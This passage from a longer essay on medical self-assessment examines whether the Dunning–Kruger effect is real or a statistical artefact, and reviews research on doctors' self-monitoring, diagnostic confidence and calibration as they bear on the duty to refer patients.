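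In the second logic study, 140 students tried ten problems about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then had a lesson of about ten minutes on solving such problems, and all of them went back over their own answers and marked which they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The taught students in this group now believed they had solved one problem, while the untaught students raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

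Kruger and Dunning expected poor performers to overrate themselves mainly where knowing about a task and doing it well are nearly the same thing. This is true of grammar but not of golf, where a bad player can see where the ball went. People must also know enough to come up with some answer. Most people realise they can't diagnose acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, for example, a rare inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Diagnosis in general practice seems to meet both conditions, since a general practitioner can nearly always think of some illness that fits.

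### The medical versions

Hodges, Regehr and Martin published an early medical version of the Cornell research in 2001, in which trainees assessed their own interviewing skills. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 2001 study found the same pattern as at Cornell, and that the best trainees judged themselves more accurately after seeing how others performed.

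Lipsett, Harris and Downing (2011), in *Resident Self-Other Assessor Agreement*, studied 62 surgical residents at Johns Hopkins over a year. The residents rated themselves on nine competencies, from clinical judgement to teamwork, on a five-point scale. Peers, nurses and attending physicians (the senior doctors who supervise residents) rated them too. Correlations between the self-ratings and the other ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.49, which is fairly high for this kind of study.

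Lipsett and colleagues then divided the residents into quarters by the ratings others gave them, and added up the differences between self-ratings and others' ratings over all nine competencies. Compared with the nurses' ratings, the bottom quarter overrated themselves by 5.1 points in total, or nearly 0.6 per competency, and the top quarter underrated themselves by 2.4. Compared with the attending physicians' ratings, the bottom quarter overrated themselves by only 0.4 points, and the top quarter underrated themselves by 2.0. The bottom quarter overrated themselves mostly on behaviour, such as communication and teamwork. On clinical judgement, follow-up care and medical knowledge, which are closest to what a referral requires, they rated themselves very slightly lower than the attending physicians did.

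The residents also gave themselves a single overall rating, and all four quarters overrated themselves. The bottom quarter did so by 1.2 to 1.5 points, depending on whose ratings theirs were compared with, and the top quarter by 0.2 to 0.4. Lipsett and colleagues conclude that the weakest residents are the least able to identify their weaknesses. Their figures support this for the overall rating and for the comparison with nurses' ratings. But on the separate competencies, the best residents' self-ratings differed more from the ratings given by peers and attending physicians than the worst residents' self-ratings did.

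The study closest to independent practice is *Self and peer assessment of pediatricians, psychiatrists and medicine specialists* (2006), which covered 304 specialists. Each rated themselves on 38 items, and about eight peers rated them on the same items. Specialists in the bottom quarter by peer rating tended to rate themselves 30 to 40 percentile ranks higher than their peers did, while those in the top quarter rated themselves 30 to 40 ranks lower.

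### How a weak correlation produces the same pattern

The errors of the best and worst specialists were about the same size, as they would be if the worst had no special blindness at all. Suppose that ability (a) and self-rating (s) both follow the bell curve, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that every doctor's self-rating follows the same rule:

s = r·a + noise

The noise is equally large for good and bad doctors, so all doctors have equal insight into their own ability. The noise averages to zero over a large group, so the group's average self-rating is r times its average ability.

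If doctors' scores follow a bell curve, those in the bottom quarter score below −0.67 standard deviations and average −1.27. If the correlation between scores and self-ratings (r) is 0.2, roughly what Tracey found among general practitioners, their self-ratings average 0.2 × −1.27, or −0.25. They therefore appear to overrate themselves by 1.02 standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the results if all doctors also rate themselves half a standard deviation too high.

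| Quarter by ability | Average ability | Average self-rating | Apparent error | Apparent error if everyone adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | −0.25 | +1.02 | +1.52 |
| Second | −0.32 | −0.06 | +0.26 | +0.76 |
| Third | +0.32 | +0.06 | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| Top | +1.27 | +0.25 | −1.02 | −0.52 |

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. The same thing happens when the imaginary doctors are sorted by self-rating instead. Those who rate themselves lowest average −1.27 in self-rating and −0.25 in ability, so they seem far too modest. According to an article from McGill University, Patrick McKnight, a psychologist who had been teaching the Dunning–Kruger effect to students, reran one critic's analysis and decided that the effect was an artefact of measurement.

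The results for the 304 specialists fit this model well. If the correlation between self-rankings and peer rankings were 0.2, the bottom quarter would average about the 12th percentile in their peers' ranking and the 43rd in their own, a gap of about 30 points. With no correlation, the gap would be about 38 points. The reported gap was 30 to 40 points, and the top quarter underrated themselves by a similar amount.

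Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression alone should make the best and worst students equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as the top. But a general tendency to rate oneself above average also makes the errors unequal, as the last column of the table shows. In the grammar study, students on average placed their test performance 18 percentile points too high. The bottom quarter were 51 points too high and the top quarter 19 too low. Subtracting the shared 18 points leaves errors of +33 and −37, which are nearly equal in size. The surgical residents' overall ratings show the same pattern. Adding 0.4 points for regression to a shared excess of about 0.8 gives the bottom quarter's error against the attending physicians' ratings, and subtracting 0.4 gives the top quarter's.

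The shared error can also be in the opposite direction. Burson, Larrick and Klayman, whose experiments Ehrlinger and colleagues describe, gave people tasks that felt either easy or hard. After an easy task, almost everyone thought they had beaten their peers, so the worst performers appeared to overrate themselves greatly. Almost everyone thought they had done badly after a hard task, which made the worst performers appear accurate and the best appear to underrate themselves greatly. Ehrlinger and colleagues respond that Kruger and Dunning's tests were not easy, with average scores between 49% and 66%, and that the bottom quarter still overrated themselves.

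### Attempts to separate the artefact from a real deficit

Some regression comes from unreliable tests. A student who knows his ability perfectly still seems to overrate himself if an unlucky day puts him in the bottom quarter. Krueger and Mueller corrected for this in 2002, and much of the over- and underestimation in their data disappeared. In a reply to critics in The Psychologist, defenders of the effect point out that it shrinks but survives when researchers sort students by their grades in earlier courses. Sorting this way keeps one unreliable test from both selecting the weak students and measuring their error.

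That result rules out bad luck on the test as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the weakest doctors have a special deficit in self-knowledge. The gap of 1.02 in the table is calculated as if ability were measured perfectly. It arises because self-knowledge is poor at every level, so correcting for an unreliable test won't remove it.

The card experiment is better evidence, because a lesson given after the test cannot change anyone's score. It shows that people need to know how to solve a problem before they can tell that they got it wrong. It is less convincing evidence that weak students started with less insight than strong ones. A student who assumed that all ten of his answers were right would judge all ten correctly if he had a perfect score, and none correctly if he had solved nothing. A post on the blog Replication Index makes a related point, that people who make few mistakes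 have few to overlook. If two doctors each recognise half of their wrong diagnoses, and one is wrong about 30 patients in 100 and the other about 10, the first overlooks 15 errors and the second 5, though they are equally perceptive. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) builds such limits into its model, since someone with a score near zero can hardly underestimate it.

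A fairer test is to check whether self-ratings relate to ability differently among the weakest performers. If weak performers are especially bad at judging themselves, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the line relating self-rating to ability, or that line should flatten at the low end. Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for both patterns in 2020, using measured and self-estimated intelligence in a sample of the general public. They found that people misjudged their intelligence by about as much at every level, and concluded that the tendency of the weakest to overrate themselves most is mostly a statistical artefact.

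Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that this even scatter probably came from how the researchers coded participants' answers. Participants had rated their intelligence against other people's, and the researchers converted the ratings to IQ points in equal steps. IQ follows a bell curve, so the steps should probably have been wider towards the extremes, where there are few people. Changing the step widths changes how large the errors look among the lowest scorers, which is what is in dispute.

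Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) compared the two explanations in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. In their model, people start with a belief about their own ability and revise it after each question, depending on whether their answer seemed right. If that sense of rightness is unreliable, a sensible person won't revise the starting belief much. Low scorers who began with a good opinion of themselves will then overestimate their score, even if they detect errors as well as anyone. A second version adds Kruger and Dunning's idea that less skilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen and colleagues reran two of the original studies with about 4,000 people, and the second version fitted the results better.

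This is probably the best evidence that some of the deficit is real, at least for grammar and logic. It may not extend to every field, as *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports little sign of it there. The medical studies can't show whether the deficit is real in doctors, because they sort people into quarters and compare averages, and regression to the mean would produce much the same result.

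### What the dispute changes

The cause of this pattern matters for training. If Kruger and Dunning are right, telling weak doctors to be humbler will do little, because they don't know which of their judgements to doubt. Teaching them the subject would improve both their work and their ability to judge it. In Leopold's injection course, practitioners' confidence began to match their skill only after a lesson, which fits this explanation. If regression to the mean explains most of the pattern, strong doctors misjudge their standing about as badly as weak ones, and there is little reason to reserve feedback for the weakest.

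It matters less for the duty to refer. In the model with a correlation of 0.2 and no special blindness, only about a third of the weakest quarter of doctors would also be in the lowest quarter by self-rating, compared with 25% by chance. About 40% would be in the upper half by self-rating. A hospital that asked its least confident quarter to refer more patients would miss about two-thirds of its weakest doctors, and about one in six of the doctors it asked would be among its strongest.

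In *Do medical students and young physicians assess reliably their self-efficacy*, Norwegian researchers filmed 62 students talking to an actor who played a patient, once just before graduation and again after an 18-month internship. Before graduation, the students' confidence in their communication skills was unrelated to observers' ratings. After the internship, those who were more confident tended to be rated lower. Men were more confident than women whether observers had rated them low, medium or high.

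Relying on self-ratings is a problem for hospitals and patients whether or not weak doctors are especially bad at judging their own competence. If they are, even fewer of them would rate themselves low. In Kruger and Dunning's first logic study, the worst and best quarters of participants gave almost the same estimate of their own scores, so nobody could have used those estimates to tell which group needed help.

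## Noticing in the middle of a case that it is beyond one's competence

A doctor seeing a patient needs to know whether he can treat that patient, not how he ranks among his colleagues. In 2005 Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, two researchers in medical education, used this distinction to answer the pessimistic findings about self-assessment. They argued that safe practice requires a doctor to notice when he lacks the knowledge or skill to make a good decision about a particular patient, and that this ability differs from rating one's strengths and weaknesses in general. If they are right, most research on self-assessment has tested an ability that matters little to the duty to refer.

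Eva and Regehr still saw uses for general self-knowledge. It lets doctors avoid or study their weak areas and act with suitable confidence in their strong ones. But doctors make such plans only now and then, whereas during a consultation they have to keep checking whether they are solving the problem at hand. Eva and Regehr wanted researchers to study these repeated checks, which the two later called self-monitoring.

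### Experiments with questions people could put off

In 2007 Eva and Regehr looked for signs of self-monitoring in a computer test of general knowledge, in which participants had to supply the answers themselves. Participants took longer over questions they went on to get wrong. When they could skip questions, they skipped ones they would probably have missed. Given a choice of subject areas, they chose in an order that suited their accuracy. (Ranking one's subjects is really a general judgement, so these people had some general self-knowledge too.)

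*Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring* (Eva and Regehr, 2011) describes two further studies. Participants first answered only the questions they felt confident about and deferred the rest. They then gave their best guess on the deferred questions, so the researchers could check whether deferring had been wise. Accuracy was strongly related to the decision to answer or defer, to the time that decision took, and to participants' confidence in the answers they gave. But participants estimated their overall performance as poorly as those in earlier research had.

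Psychologists had already used a similar procedure. In experiments by Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, which Fraundorf and colleagues review, participants lost money for wrong answers but not for skipping a question. When they later had to answer every question, they did much worse on the ones they had skipped.

In *Influences on medical students’ self‐regulated learning after test completion*, Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012) ran the experiment with 67 medical students and a multiple-choice test. The students got 71% of the questions they attempted right, compared with 40% of those they deferred. Their average confidence was 70 for right answers and 46 for wrong ones. When they saw the correct answers afterwards, they spent about twice as long reviewing questions they had got wrong as those they had got right (8.3 seconds against 4.0). They paid particular attention to questions where they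 had misjudged what they knew.

The students had some idea of what they didn't know. But if each deferred question had been a referred patient, they would have misdiagnosed 29 of every 100 patients they kept, and could have correctly diagnosed 40 of every 100 they sent away. Accuracy of 71% on answered questions and 40% on deferred ones gives a discrimination score of at most about 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), whatever share of the questions the students deferred. That is a modest score, though the choice between answering and deferring is a crude measure, and the students' confidence ratings may well have separated right answers from wrong ones better. By comparison, using the Auckland doctors' self-ratings to pick the more knowledgeable of two doctors would give the right answer about 56% of the time.

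People may misjudge their total score despite monitoring single questions fairly well because an overall estimate requires them to add up many moments of certainty and doubt. Some of the contrast probably comes from how researchers measure the two abilities. Studies of self-assessment usually compare people with similar training, who may differ little in ability, whereas studies of self-monitoring compare questions, which can range from trivial to impossible. It is easier to tell an easy question from an impossible one than to know whether one is slightly better than one's colleagues. The experiments therefore don't prove that people have a separate, more accurate ability to judge single cases, though a doctor deciding on a referral still faces the easier of the two tasks.

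### Doubts during a licensing examination

The Medical Council of Canada's Qualifying Examination Part I has higher stakes than a quiz, since medical students usually take it at the end of medical school in order to enter supervised practice. At one sitting, the computer recorded how long each of 3,597 candidates spent on each of 196 multiple-choice questions, whether they flagged the question for another look, and whether they changed their first answer. Researchers then compared the questions that candidates had first answered correctly with those they had first answered wrongly.

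| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the question | 56.5 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Flagged for another look | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| First answer changed | 8.4% | 24.0% |

The difference in time was consistent across candidates. Among those who did well overall, the average difference was 2.17 times its standard deviation across candidates. If the differences follow a bell curve, more than 98% of these candidates were slower, on average, when they were wrong. Among the weakest candidates the ratio was 1.20, which corresponds to about 88%. Practising doctors seem to slow down too. In 1989 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues found that physicians took longer over skin diagnoses that turned out to be wrong.

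These effect sizes show that nearly every candidate slowed down somewhat when wrong, averaged over many questions. But a doctor sees one patient at a time, and the averages don't establish that hesitation over a single question is a reliable warning. Difficult questions also take longer to work through, whether or not the candidate senses a mistake.

Flagging a question is closer to deciding that one needs help, and candidates flagged only a tenth of their wrong first answers. That probably understates how often they doubted their answers, because flagging was optional and some may have seen no point in returning to a question they couldn't answer. They also left about three-quarters of their wrong first answers unchanged, though a candidate who doubts an answer may not have a better one.

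The weakest candidates flagged fewer questions than the strongest (4.2% against 12.4%), and on all three measures their behaviour differed less between right and wrong answers. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, but it was found in behaviour rather than self-ratings. It need not mean that weak candidates are less self-aware by nature, since strong candidates know enough medicine to recognise trouble in more subjects and may also have better examination technique. The three measures barely correlated with each other (0.04 to 0.21), so candidates who slowed down at the right moments were often not the ones who flagged the right questions. Knowing one's limits doesn't seem to be a single trait that a medical school could test for.

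### How people infer what they know

People cannot inspect their own knowledge directly, so they judge whether they know something by cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that these judgments are reasonably accurate in many circumstances but go wrong in systematic ways, and that people sometimes keep making the errors even after the errors are explained to them.

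Speed is one of the best-studied cues. It is a reasonable one, because right answers generally come to mind faster than wrong ones, but Koriat (2008) points out that people are also more confident in wrong answers when they come quickly. He cites an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, who showed participants possible answers to general-knowledge questions in advance. Participants then recalled those answers faster and were more confident in them. Similarly, a doctor who has seen several patients with pneumonia in a week may think of pneumonia sooner for the next patient and be more confident in the diagnosis, though the earlier cases are weak evidence of what this patient has.

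People also predict their own memory less accurately right after studying. Fraundorf and colleagues report a meta-analysis of experiments in which people studied something and predicted whether they would remember it. Predictions made after a delay correlated with later performance at 0.75, compared with 0.42 for predictions made immediately after studying. The usual explanation is that freshly studied material comes to mind easily whether or not it will last. A doctor leaving a lecture on a new treatment is therefore poorly placed to judge whether he will remember the details when he needs them.

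Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes a more general mechanism. When people choose between two answers, they call up a sample of thoughts about the question, and they are more confident the more consistently those thoughts support the answer they choose. In this model, confidence is an estimate of how likely they would be to choose the same answer again with a fresh sample.

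Suppose a doctor is choosing between pneumonia and embolism. He thinks of five considerations, each with an 80% chance of favouring pneumonia, and picks the diagnosis that most of them favour. He will choose pneumonia 94% of the time, and in about a third of those cases all five considerations will agree, so he will feel sure. In the 6% of cases where he chooses embolism, the split will nearly always be three to two, and he will feel hesitant. These figures are the same whichever illness the patient has, as long as it looks the same to him. If she has pneumonia, his confidence is a good guide to whether he is right. If she has an embolism that looks like pneumonia, he will usually be wrong, often while feeling sure, and will feel hesitant in the few cases where he is right.

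The model implies that people who draw on the same stock of thoughts tend to make the same mistakes with the same confidence. Koriat (2019) therefore predicts that confidence in a choice tracks how likely other people are to make the same choice, even though people mean their confidence as a judgement of accuracy. If that holds in medicine, a general practitioner's confidence is a fair guide to what other general practitioners would conclude, but a decision to refer depends on what a specialist would conclude. Two specialists later called Flamm's diagnosis reasonable for a general practitioner, so his confidence may have accurately reflected ordinary medical opinion.

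### Slowing down in surgery

Carol-anne Moulton, a Canadian surgeon, has studied with Regehr and other colleagues how surgeons monitor themselves while operating. Experienced surgeons do much of an operation by habit. Moulton and her colleagues argue that expert judgement includes recognising when habit is no longer enough and changing to slower, more deliberate work, which they call "slowing down when you should". An unexpected tumour or an unusual arrangement of organs might prompt the change. The surgeon may then stop the operation altogether, have distractions removed from the room, or ignore the surroundings and concentrate on the task. Moulton's team found that experienced surgeons did watch for such moments, and avoided potential errors by paying more attention when something unusual came up.

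This research is closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice test is, and it shows that surgeons monitor themselves continually as part of their skilled work, partly without putting it into words. It is weaker evidence of how often self-monitoring succeeds. To measure that, someone other than the surgeon would have to identify the moments when the surgeon should have slowed down and didn't.

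Surgeons also depend on cues they can perceive, such as the sight of an unexpected tumour. The cochlear implant surgeons in the study by Aebischer and colleagues often had no such cue, because they could not feel many of the forces involved.

### The argument in medical ethics

The American Medical Association's ethics council adopted much of this reasoning when it prepared its opinion on competence. In *Competence, Self-Assessment and Self-Awareness* (2019), the council concedes that doctors and trainees tend to judge their peers more accurately than themselves, and that self-assessment tools are not enough to establish that a doctor gives safe care. It considers feedback from other people essential, though doctors may avoid asking for it because they fear looking incompetent.

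The council then quotes Eva and Regehr's argument about safe practice and cites the work on surgeons. It concludes that doctors must monitor themselves in the moment if they are to practise "at the top of their expertise but not beyond it". Doctors who sense that they have reached their limits can slow down, look something up, consult a colleague or decline the case. The duty now depends less on doctors' ability to judge their competence in general, which research had found to be poor, and more on their ability to notice their limits during a case, which looked better. The change is reasonable, but the experiments behind it used quiz and examination questions, and nobody had established how far the results applied to clinics.

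The council itself gives many reasons why awareness in the moment might fail. Doctors look for information that confirms what they already believe and rely too much on examples that come easily to mind. Interruptions can make them forget what they meant to do next, and a bereavement or a reorganised practice can affect their work. Illness can leave a doctor unable to see that anything is wrong. In that case, the council says, doctors must rely on colleagues, family or even patients to tell them, and they are not necessarily to blame unless they refuse to act once told.

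A healthy doctor who has made an ordinary mistake may be just as unaware of it. The council recommends that he think of reasons why he might be wrong and try to disprove his diagnosis. This is good advice if he does it routinely, even when he feels sure, because waiting until he has a doubt won't help with the mistakes he hasn't noticed.

### When nothing seems wrong

In the experiments, the researchers told participants when to monitor themselves. Agrawal's students had explicit instructions to decide, for every question, whether they were confident enough to answer it, and everyone taking a test knows that some of their answers will be wrong. A general practitioner seeing her twentieth patient of the day has no such instruction, and for most of those patients the obvious diagnosis may well be correct.

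Multiple-choice tests also help people to doubt themselves by showing them the alternatives. Each question in the Canadian examination listed the correct answer among five options, so a candidate who thought of pneumonia would have seen embolism on the screen if it was the answer, and that alone could have made them hesitate or change their answer. There was no such list when Mrs King coughed up blood. Eva and Regehr's 2007 test avoided this problem because participants had to think of the answers themselves, but it tested general knowledge, where people often know that they have never learned the answer.

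Many of the errors that doctors catch by monitoring themselves are probably of that kind. A doctor who can't place a rash thinks of no diagnosis, or of several, and can tell from the delay that he is in difficulty, so he is likely to refer the patient. If he mistakes the rash for one he knows well, he thinks of a diagnosis at once and feels the ease that usually goes with being right. He is then unlikely to refer the patient, who also needs someone with more knowledge.

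Regehr himself has stressed how hard the second kind of error is to notice. In *The real problem of self-assessment*, the slides for a talk, Regehr (2021) notes that people are least likely to be self-aware in the areas where they most need to be. He was discussing self-assessment, but he relies on Kruger and Dunning's explanation, which applies just as much to a doctor judging a diagnosis he has just made.

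Fraundorf and colleagues describe a related disagreement about what doctors should be good at. Eva and Regehr think doctors rarely need to know their overall level and mainly need discrimination, the ability to pick out the cases that call for more care. Other researchers think poor calibration, particularly overconfidence, is the bigger problem. Doctors often don't find out about their errors, since a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go elsewhere or die. Fraundorf and colleagues believe that discrimination and calibration both matter and that too little research compares them directly. Agrawal's students learned the right answer to every question within minutes, which makes both abilities easier to improve than they are in general practice.

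In practice, unlike in an examination, a doctor monitoring himself usually has more than one chance to notice a mistake. Eva and Regehr described a check that doctors repeat as a problem develops, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the illness may not progress as the doctor expects. To notice this, he may only need to understand the illness he believes he is treating. Flamm did not have to know how embolism presents to see that Mrs King's supposed pneumonia was lasting too long and that antibiotics were not curing it. But he did not stop trusting his diagnosis until more than six weeks after she had first asked to see Duke.

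## How well confidence in a diagnosis tracks its correctness

Quizzes and licensing examinations don't show how well doctors monitor themselves when diagnosing a patient. Several research groups have come closer to practice by giving doctors written cases or photographs, asking for a diagnosis, and then asking how sure they are of it. Few studies have involved real patients. According to *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, researchers have mainly measured certainty through such cases, simulations, or questionnaires after the event.

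In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four cases, two fairly easy and two hard. The information came in four stages, much as it would in practice: history, physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage the internists listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10.

The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones, so accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points while confidence fell by less than one point. A rating of 6.4 may not mean "64% sure", but it is far too high on almost any interpretation for diagnoses that were wrong 94% of the time. More confident internists also requested fewer further tests.

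Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, cite this experiment as a sign that clinicians often don't know when they need more time or help. The experiment is good evidence that confidence can be badly misplaced, but weaker evidence of how often it is, because it included only two hard cases. A case that almost every internist gets wrong probably looks like a different condition, and Koriat's model of confidence predicts that people will feel sure of the wrong answer in such cases.

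Confidence varied almost as little in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. Across seven cases, average confidence ranged from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. People who were sure about one case tended to be sure about the rest, with correlations of about 0.7. A confidence rating therefore seems to depend on the person's habits as well as the case.

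Doctors can also grow more confident as they learn more about a patient, without becoming much more accurate. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an older experiment in which Oskamp had clinicians diagnose a single patient in stages, giving them more of the history and more test results each time. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

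### Which diagnoses doctors would want help with

Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, measured confidence in a way that resembles the decision to refer. They wrote two- to four-page summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. For each case, participants listed possible diagnoses and then rated how likely they would be to seek help at that point. The researchers treated a low likelihood as confidence and counted a list as correct if it included the true diagnosis.

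According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), participants diagnosed 40% of cases correctly overall. Faculty were right in 50% of cases and residents in 44%, which implies about 26% for students. The cases were hard partly because the summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. Confidence matched correctness in 64% of cases for faculty, 63% for residents and 78% for students.

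The students' figure looks the best and is the least impressive. A student who asked for help with every case would have matched 74% of the time, simply because 74% of the students' diagnoses were wrong. Friedman's own explanation is that the students were out of their depth and knew it. The percentages for each group are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 100 diagnoses:

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
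|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and confident | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| Right, but would seek help | 16 | 22 | 23 |
| Wrong, and would seek help | 68 | 41 | 37 |
| Wrong, but confident | 6 | 15 | 13 |

Faculty internists would have sought help with about three-quarters of their wrong diagnoses (37 of 50), which is better than one might expect from Meyer's results, but also with nearly half of their right ones. They were content to handle 40 of every 100 diagnoses alone, and about a third of those were wrong. Residents did slightly worse on both counts. Friedman and colleagues report the agreement between confidence and correctness as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.285 for faculty and 0.227 for residents.

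In all three groups in this experiment, most of the mismatches between confidence and correctness were correct diagnoses that the participant doubted, though later writers sometimes cite it as evidence that doctors are overconfident. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that such doubts can do harm too, because a doctor may seek advice and then abandon a correct diagnosis. Friedman was more worried about doctors who are wrong and sure, since they don't look for more information and may resist it when offered.

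One weakness of the measure is that it mixes confidence with willingness to ask for help. An internist may be fairly sure of a diagnosis but want a colleague's opinion out of caution, or may have doubts and be too proud to mention them.

Staal and colleagues asked 117 internal medicine residents, from two Dutch centres and one American one, separate questions about confidence and help. The residents first judged six cases that came with a suggested diagnosis, then diagnosed eight new cases. Half of the new cases resembled one they had just seen but had a different cause. The researchers hoped this resemblance would lead residents to repeat the earlier diagnosis. It mostly did not, so they compared correct diagnoses with incorrect ones of every kind.

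Residents were about 12 points more confident, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they were right than when they were wrong. They were also quicker when right, taking 115 seconds a case compared with 129. Each resident was compared with themselves, so these differences can't be due to better doctors being faster and surer. In the few cases where a resident mistakenly repeated the earlier diagnosis, they took 115 seconds, the same as for a correct diagnosis, and their confidence fell between the levels for right answers and for other mistakes. Only 28 residents made such mistakes, so this evidence is weak, but it is what one would expect if doctors have less sense that something is wrong when an error comes easily to mind.

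The same residents' average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy (R² = 0.03, a correlation of about 0.17). The Auckland doctors' opinions of their own knowledge were about as weakly related to their test scores. Eight cases are too few to measure a resident's accuracy well, so the true correlation among the residents may be somewhat stronger. Still, the contrast supports Eva and Regehr's distinction, this time with doctors and clinical cases. Residents had a usable sense of which of their own diagnoses were doubtful, but their general level of confidence was a poor guide to which residents were more accurate.

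Residents' requests for further resources barely reflected their doubts. They wanted at least one in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had been given help only when they asked, they would have received none in about a third of the cases they got wrong.

### When calibration and discrimination come apart

Staal and colleagues call their R² a measure of calibration, as other medical researchers do, but like any correlation it can't detect overconfidence. Three recent studies make it easier to distinguish calibration from discrimination.

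In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. Confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by 6.3 percentage points among dermatologists, 5.5 among residents and 14.8 among students.

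The residents were at least as well calibrated as the specialists. Their confidence seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones less well, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the students' confidence did not reliably separate them. The specialists were also the most likely to respond to doubt with a biopsy, a consultation or treatment. They were right about 80% of the time in their fastest answers and 50% in their slowest, which suggests that slowness was more a sign of a difficult case than a way to resolve it.

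Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants identified 63% of them, with average confidence of 69%. In 12% of their judgements of these ten photographs, they missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing. They would probably do better in a clinic, since they saw no patient history or magnified images. But a doctor who dismisses a melanoma in this way sees no reason to refer the patient.

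Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, showed 157 dermatologists and dermatology residents, mostly trained in Italy, magnified images of pigmented marks on the face that pathologists had already identified. In telling melanoma from everything else, participants were right 78% of the time when confident, 66% when uncertain and 61% when not confident. Confident judgements were more often right, but more than a fifth of them were wrong. About 58% of the marks in the image collection were not melanoma, so always answering "not melanoma" would have been nearly as accurate as the judgements made without confidence.

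Doctors with more than eight years' experience of the magnifying instrument felt confident in 65% of their assessments, compared with 28% for those with less than a year. The two groups were almost equally accurate when choosing among six diagnoses (49% and 48%). When doctors felt confident, they were right about equally often at every level of experience, between 76% and 80% of the time in spotting melanoma, so the experienced doctors' confidence was no less reliable than the beginners', even though they felt it more often. Under a rule to refer whenever unsure, the beginners would have referred patients about twice as often as the most experienced doctors.

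The doctors in the third study were underconfident on average. In Turkey, two physicians must agree before a patient can be declared brain-dead, and one of them must be a specialist in anaesthesiology or intensive care. Yanatma and Kaya (2026), in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, asked 206 anaesthesiology residents 13 questions about determining brain death and had them mark each answer as confident or not confident. The residents got 80.9% of the answers right but were confident in only 64.2% of them, a gap that Yanatma and Kaya describe as underconfidence of 16.7 percentage points.

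The researchers acknowledge that this figure should be interpreted cautiously, because a yes-or-no choice can't measure calibration properly. A resident who calls herself confident only when she is at least 90% sure will look underconfident even if she judges every probability perfectly. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is easier to judge from the results. Confident answers were right 90.8% of the time, and the others 63.3%.

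Half of the residents (50.5%) nevertheless gave at least one wrong answer with confidence. This sounds as if half of them were dangerously sure of themselves, but it is about what a low error rate produces over 13 questions. Residents made a confident error on 5.9% of questions on average. If everyone had the same 5.9% chance on every question, independently, the share making at least one would be

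1 − (1 − 0.059)¹³ ≈ 55%

The errors depended more on the subject than on the resident. Seniority, teaching and experience did not predict who would make them, and a few reckless people did not account for most of them. Almost 15% of residents were confidently wrong about whether a limb that moves in response to pain rules out brain death (it need not, because the spinal cord can produce such movements by itself). Among those who felt confident on that question, about 31% were wrong. Nobody was confidently wrong about the effect of sedatives on brain-wave recordings. Confidence was therefore a reliable guide on only some topics, and residents could not tell which ones from the feeling alone.

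Yanatma and Kaya also asked for a general self-assessment. Only 18% of the residents felt they would be prepared to make these determinations once qualified, and they scored about the same on the knowledge questions as the others. Feeling prepared correlated with how often a resident ticked "confident" (0.29) but not with how often they were right (0.03), even though the residents' confidence in individual answers tracked correctness reasonably well. Feeling prepared may involve more than knowledge, such as being able to talk to the family.

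Three of these studies give enough detail to put discrimination on the scale that runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect):

| | Average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, students | −10 | 0.65 |
| Friedman and colleagues, residents | −7 | 0.62 |
| Friedman and colleagues, faculty | −10 | 0.64 |
| Helm and colleagues, students | +15 | 0.54 |
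| Helm and colleagues, residents | +6 | 0.62 |
| Helm and colleagues, dermatologists | +6 | 0.68 |
| Yanatma and Kaya, residents | −17 | 0.70 |

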